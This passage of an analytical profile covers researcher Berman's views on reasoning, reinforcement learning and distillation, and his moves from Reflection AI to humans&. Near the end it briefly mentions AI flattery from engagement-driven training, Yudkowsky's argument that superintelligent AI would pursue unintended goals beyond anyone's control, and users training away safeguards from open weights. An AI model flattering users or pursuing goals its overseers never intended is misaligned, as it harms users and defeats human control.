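Berman agreed with the many critics who say that neural networks learn only what is in their training data, but not with their conclusion that the networks can never generalise far beyond it. He argued that training can teach reasoning, and that a model that had learned reasoning in a pure form could use it to learn everything else. He saw reinforcement learning as the way to teach it. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for being right rather than for producing plausible text, as text prediction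 does, and he thought this pushes the network towards logical consistency.

The symmetry example is weaker evidence of bad reasoning than it looks. A model that calls a lopsided shape symmetrical may be reasoning badly, but it may also be misreading the grid, which models had a history of doing. If Grok-4 misread the shape, sound logic would still have led to a false instruction.

Human reasoning also seems to be partly tied to familiar subjects. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Only about one in ten gives the correct answer, A and 7. When the rule is that people drinking beer must be over the legal age, most people correctly check the beer drinker and the underage person,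 even though the logic is identical. Berman could still be right that the problem is much worse in models.

ARC Prize reached a similar view of the models, writing in 2025 that their reasoning was "tied to model knowledge" and that they did well where they had broad knowledge of a subject and a way to check their answers. It listed separating knowledge from reasoning among the problems that still needed new ideas. This support is not entirely independent, since Berman and ARC Prize both work from Chollet's idea of intelligence and studied the same puzzles.

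The later scores are mixed evidence for Berman's theory. Inkling 2 Small and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solve about 80% of ARC-AGI-2 but almost none of ARC-AGI-3, as the theory would predict if their skill were tied to the grid format. But ARC-AGI-3 also requires exploration and memory, so their low scores may not reflect a failure of reasoning. The strongest models do well on both. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, wrote them down as compact logical statements, and used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. This looks much like the general skill Berman thought was missing in 2025.

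The rise on ARC-AGI-2 is weaker evidence of transfer, because the models have probably trained on similar puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model used "green" for the number 3 and "magenta" for 6. Those are the benchmark's colour codes, but the prompt had not included them. Training on many similar puzzles could raise a score without improving a model's logic elsewhere.

Berman's remedy also has a gap. Reinforcement learning usually rewards the final answer, and a model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. And if training on mathematics produces only mathematical logic, as he argued, it isn't obvious why reinforcement learning on mathematics would produce anything more general. His argument seems to require that separate skills merge once a model has practised enough subjects, but he offered no experiment that shows this. One test would be to train a model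 by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone and measure how much it improved in other areas, such as law or grid puzzles. Leaderboard scores can't settle the question, because the companies train their models on many subjects at once.

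## Post-training research at Reflection AI and humans&

Berman set both of his ARC-AGI records with programs that used models trained by other companies. In his September 2025 post, he wrote that he had been training large models himself, with reinforcement learning, since the first record, but he did not say where.

Berman could have worked at Reflection AI only at the end of that period. He told TWiT that he submitted his second entry before he joined the company, and the entry used Grok-4, which xAI released in July 2025. He had published the write-up by 17 September, when Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, linked to it. On 27 September, Machine Learning Street Talk introduced him as a Reflection researcher, so he joined between July and late September.

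The earlier work probably took place at Ndea, Chollet and Knoop's lab. The best evidence is Berman's January 2025 post about the architecture "we're building" there. His Machine Learning Street Talk interview is weaker evidence. The reference list that VoiceRank reproduces places a mention of Ndea at 5:35, a minute after the Hawkins book and before any discussion of method, when a guest would usually describe his career. But Ndea may have come up only because Chollet also invented the benchmark they were there to discuss. What Berman did at Ndea, and for how long, is unclear.

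### Reflection AI

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, two former Google DeepMind researchers, founded Reflection in 2024. Both had worked on post-training for Google's Gemini models. Antonoglou had earlier been one of the main engineers on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

In Sequoia Capital's *Reflection AI’s Misha Laskin on the AlphaGo Moment for LLMs*, Laskin argued that language models could attempt almost anything but failed at long tasks because small errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a 20-step task without a mistake only about 36% of the time. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. It combined learning with search, which means exploring many possible plans and choosing the best, and Laskin wanted to give language models the same combination. Berman's ARC-AGI programs were a simple version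 of this idea, with the search added outside the model.

Reflection first planned to build agents that could browse the web and write code. In 2025 it launched Asimov. Chowdhery (2025) describes it in *RL for Autonomous Coding* as a code-understanding tool that draws on a company's codebase, documents and team discussions. By November the company had raised $2 billion, and Berman told TWiT that its main goal was a frontier open-weight model, which anybody can download and run on their own computers.

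He saw unmet demand from businesses and governments that cannot send private data to OpenAI or Anthropic. Some of them also have reasons to avoid Chinese models, which were then the best open ones. He also liked the idea of giving researchers a strong model they could take apart and retrain.

Berman was a post-training researcher at Reflection AI, but said he couldn't discuss the details of his work. The company's first priority was to apply proven methods well, and research came second. He said the line between pre-training and post-training was so blurry that Reflection just called it all training. He found it more useful to distinguish training by its objective. Training a model on sample conversations counts as post-training, but the model still learns to predict the next piece of text, as it does in pre-training. In reinforcement learning, it learns from answers it wrote itself.

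The job also led him to think that the big companies' models differ a good deal in their pre-training data as well as in their post-training. He had assumed, as many people do, that the differences came mainly from post-training. He now credited much of Gemini's strength to Google's pre-training.

### A hundred attempts at one problem

Berman used a maths problem to explain reinforcement learning. The model tries the problem 100 times, and a program checks the final answers. If one of them is right, training makes the model more likely to reason the way it did in that attempt.

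He called the process very inefficient, and simple arithmetic supports this. If a model solves a problem one time in 100, a batch of 100 attempts will contain no correct answer about 37% of the time. If it solves the problem one time in 1,000, about 90% of batches will contain none. When every attempt fails, there is no good answer to reinforce, so the computation is wasted. This happens most often on the hardest problems, from which the model could learn the most.

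A success is not very informative either. A correct answer may run to thousands of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) but gets only a single score, so training reinforces the whole answer, including any wrong turns that didn't affect the result.

On-policy distillation deals with both problems. Berman had been discussing it with colleagues because of a recent paper by the AI company Thinking Machines. "On-policy" means that the student model still generates its own answers. A teacher, usually a stronger model, then scores every token by how likely the teacher would have been to generate it at that point.

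Suppose the question is 17 × 6 + 5, and the student writes that 17 × 6 is 112 and that adding 5 gives 117. The correct answer is 107. A common way to grade a token is to divide the teacher's probability for it by the student's and take the logarithm. With invented probabilities, and whole phrases in place of tokens, the grades might be:

| Student's text | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Grade |
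|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 6 is | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 112 | 0.40 | 0.01 | −3.7 |
| and adding 5 gives | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 117 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

Reinforcement learning would mark the entire answer wrong. The teacher's grades identify 112 as the mistake and don't penalize the last step, because 112 + 5 is 117. This makes the wrong answer useful, so the student needs far fewer attempts.

The drawback is that a better model must already exist. The student scores highest when it matches the teacher, so this method alone does little to make the student better than the teacher. The method is therefore more useful for catching up with the best models than for overtaking them.

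### The lunchroom dispute

Berman said researchers at Reflection argued over lunch about whether a model needs to learn from its own answers. The alternative is to train the model to predict solutions written by an expert, human or machine. This also gives the model something to learn from every token and avoids the hundred failed attempts.

Berman took a different view. "I think fundamentally we need to reinforce its own circuits," he told TWiT. He didn't explain why, but a well-known argument supports him. An expert would never write that 17 × 6 is 112, so a student that only copies experts never learns what to do after making that mistake. Once it works alone, one mistake can put it in a situation its training didn't cover, where it is likely to make another. This is the accumulation of errors that Laskin described. With on-policy distillation, the teacher grades the student in the situations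 the student itself reaches.

Berman's example was AlphaGo, though his account combined two systems. He said DeepMind first trained the program on games by strong players, then dropped the human data and let it learn by playing itself, which led it to surpass the best human and find move 37. Spectators thought that move was a mistake until it turned out to be brilliant. The AlphaGo that played it had started from human games and then improved through self-play. AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and was stronger, came a year later. Go therefore still supports his argument, although expert games helped produce the first superhuman version.

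The evidence from language models is less favourable. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a smaller model did better when trained to copy answers from the company's large R1 model than when trained directly with reinforcement learning. Copying seems to work well when a much stronger model is available. It offers less to a company whose model is already among the best, and Berman was mainly interested in reasoning that no existing model could do.

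### Webs and trees

Berman's position in the dispute fits his view of how pre-training and reinforcement learning change a network. He told TWiT that pre-training produces a "knowledge web", in which the model connects ideas that appear together but has never tested any of them. Reinforcement learning slowly turns the web into a tree, where some pieces of knowledge support others. He thought his "dead reasoning zones" might be places this process had not yet reached, and that one solution might be less pre-training and much more post-training. He had other ideas that he was not allowed to discuss.

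According to VoiceRank's summary, he and the host of Machine Learning Street Talk had settled on similar definitions in September, in which reasoning is building such trees, understanding is having them, and intelligence is how efficiently one builds them. They also discussed catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new damages what it already learned. One possible remedy was to train separate expert layers, freeze them so that later training can't alter them, and combine them as needed.

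The tree suits mathematics better than most other subjects. Berman said that "you can deduce almost everything" from simple axioms, but people can only learn the height of a mountain or the side effects of a drug by observation. He partly recognised this when he complained that pre-trained models had never tried out their ideas in the real world. But a program that checks maths answers doesn't test a model's ideas in the real world either. To build the tree he had in mind, a model would need feedback from many more sources, most of which don't have a set of correct answers to check against.

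### Joining humans&

Berman was still at Reflection on 5 November 2025. eWeek's *This $4.4B AI Startup, Backed by Jeff Bezos, Focuses on Human Workers* lists him among the early team of humans&. The article seems to date from around the company's January 2026 funding round; if so, he spent at most about six months at Reflection. eWeek names five others as the founders: Andi Peng, formerly of Anthropic; Georges Harik, Google's seventh employee; Eric Zelikman and Yuchen He, both formerly of xAI; and the Stanford professor Noah Goodman.

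On 20 January 2026, Humans& announced that it had raised $480 million at a valuation of $4.48 billion, according to Reuters' *AI startup Humans& raises $480 million at $4.5 billion valuation* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Newly launched AI startup Humans& raises $480M round backed by Nvidia, GV* (2026) reports that Harik and the investment firm SV Angel led the round, that Nvidia and Jeff Bezos took part, and that the three-month-old company had a team of about 20.

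Berman told Roko's Basilisk that he had been talking for some time with Zelikman, the chief executive, and that their conversations about self-distillation were "incredibly exciting". He wanted to work with a small group and bet on a few research directions he believed in. He also said he wouldn't have joined a company competing directly with the big laboratories, which is roughly what Reflection was trying to do with its open-weight model.

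Zelikman's and Berman's work had much in common. Scale Venture Partners, an investor in humans&, credits Zelikman with developing the reinforcement learning recipe for agents in Grok 4, the model behind Berman's second record. Zelikman was also the lead author of the 2022 paper on the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR). In STaR, a model writes out its reasoning for many questions and is trained only on the reasoning that reached the right answer. If the model gets a question wrong, it is given the correct answer and tries to write reasoning that leads there, which is then used in training as if the model had found it unaided. The improved model then repeats the process. Berman suggested much the same idea in 2024 when he proposed training Claude on its own correct ARC-AGI programs.

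Self-distillation also removes the need for a stronger teacher. Berman used the term broadly, for a model that learns from its own reasoning, acting as its own teacher. In one version, the teacher and student are copies of the same model, but the teacher is given extra information, such as a worked solution. In the earlier example, a copy that had read that 17 × 6 is 102 would give 112 a very low grade, even if the model could not have done the calculation alone. The student can then learn from the teacher's token-by-token grades.

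This works only if the model can use the extra information. If it can't follow the worked solution, its grades won't be very useful. The information also needs a source, which can be something other than an answer key. Berman recommended research on learning from written feedback, where the hint could be a comment on what went wrong. That would probably appeal to a company building assistants, because users often correct them. If a user replies "no, I meant my other sister", a copy of the model that has read the reply can tell which words in its earlier answer were mistaken. Berman did not say that humans& does this.

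### Assistants for the long term

Berman said humans& was building models that understand what people like and what motivates them, can help them over a long period, and can work with several people and AIs at once. He thought that if it succeeded, "people will genuinely love their AIs", because the AIs would understand them and act in their interests.

A colleague's essay, *On joining humans&* (2026), explains how the training might differ. Companies often train AI on whether a user likes a single reply, or on how much time people spend with a product. The essay links these short-term goals to flattery and to "AI psychosis", a popular name for delusions that long chatbot conversations seem to feed. It proposes asking whether the AI helped people reach their goals and form meaningful connections with others, and whether they still felt good about it days later.

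By those standards, love is a doubtful measure of success, since people may also love an AI that flatters them. The better measures are much harder to train on. In Berman's maths example, one mark for a whole answer already gave too little information. With these measures, one mark might cover months of conversation, with no way to tell which replies led to it, and the user's life would have changed for many other reasons too.

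One way around this is to practise on simulated people. Scale Venture Partners says Zelikman's early work on training language models to simulate users informs the company's approach. On 10 September 2026, humans& released Persimmon, which simulates group chats. *Humans And*, from the jobs site Simplify, mentions two accompanying tests, a "Trickle Test" and a Turing test with several users, meant to check how closely the simulation matches the pace of human conversation and the way people collaborate. Simplify also warns that simulating human behaviour could provoke a backlash over impersonation, privacy and manipulation.

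Reflection unveiled its Beam model on 5 October 2026. *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) described a market for Beam much like the one Berman had described eleven months earlier. Constantin (2026), in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*, reported that Beam was meant to rival the Chinese model GLM-5.2. On 16 October the company released Beam's weights and post-training recipes, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*.

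Berman had probably been gone for at least nine months by then, and it is unclear whether any of his work went into Beam or what part he played in Persimmon. The Roko's Basilisk interview is the latest good evidence of where he works, and there seems to have been no announcement that he has left humans&.

### When would it count as AGI?

Berman says AGI will have arrived when nobody can make a test that people pass and AI fails. In September 2025 he spoke of tasks that are easy for people, but by 2026 he was speaking of benchmarks that people can solve. The later wording sets a higher bar for AI because it would include problems that take an expert months.

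In November 2025 his example of such a test was ARC-AGI-3. He told TWiT that the best language models totally failed at its games, and he doubted that any had passed a first level. A year later the best models had nearly perfect scores with the right harness.

The test also doesn't specify what counts as passing. A model that answers an easy question correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get it right five times in a row only about 86% of the time. Easy questions would barely separate such a model from people if one correct answer is enough, but there is still a gap if the answer has to be right every time. People make careless mistakes too, so the same rule would have to apply to them.

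In 2025 Berman was "very confident" that companies would build what he called spiky superintelligence, which is superhuman wherever it has good training data and unreliable elsewhere. Reflection's researchers disagreed about whether anything better was possible. Berman thought it more likely than not that new ideas would lead to truly general reasoning within ten years. He expected language models to achieve this, possibly without growing any larger.

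In 2026 he told Roko's Basilisk that it was "quite plausible" that systems much closer to AGI would appear in five to ten years. He may not have shortened his earlier forecast, since "quite plausible" is weaker than "more likely than not" and a system can be much closer to AGI without reaching it. Either way, he was more cautious than Laskin, who had estimated in 2024 that "digital AGI" might be three years away.

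### As dangerous as nuclear weapons

In the TWiT interview, Leo Laporte asked Berman whether he agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who argues that if anyone builds superintelligent AI, everyone will die. Berman said no, because he thought AI would be about as dangerous as nuclear weapons, but not more.

He reasoned that affordable general intelligence would put an Einstein in everyone's pocket, and that somebody could hire an army of them for perhaps $100,000. He accepted that building a bomb takes more than Einstein's brain, but said many other dangerous things don't take much more.

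This is an argument about misuse, where a person wants to do harm and the AI helps. Yudkowsky argues that even without a malicious person involved, the AI itself would pursue goals its makers never intended and would be too capable for anyone to stop. Berman's answer gives no reason to think the Einsteins would do as they were told, so it doesn't address Yudkowsky's claim.

It also doesn't explain why the danger would be no greater than that of nuclear weapons. Only nine countries have those, largely because the materials are hard to make and easy to monitor, whereas Berman was imagining something almost anyone could afford. His comparison would make more sense if defenders gained as much from their own Einsteins as attackers did, but he did not argue that.

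The question mattered in practice to his employer at the time, because a company can't take back a model's weights once it has released them, and users can train away the safeguards. Berman had argued for open weights earlier in the same conversation, and nobody asked him how that argument fitted with the army of Einsteins.
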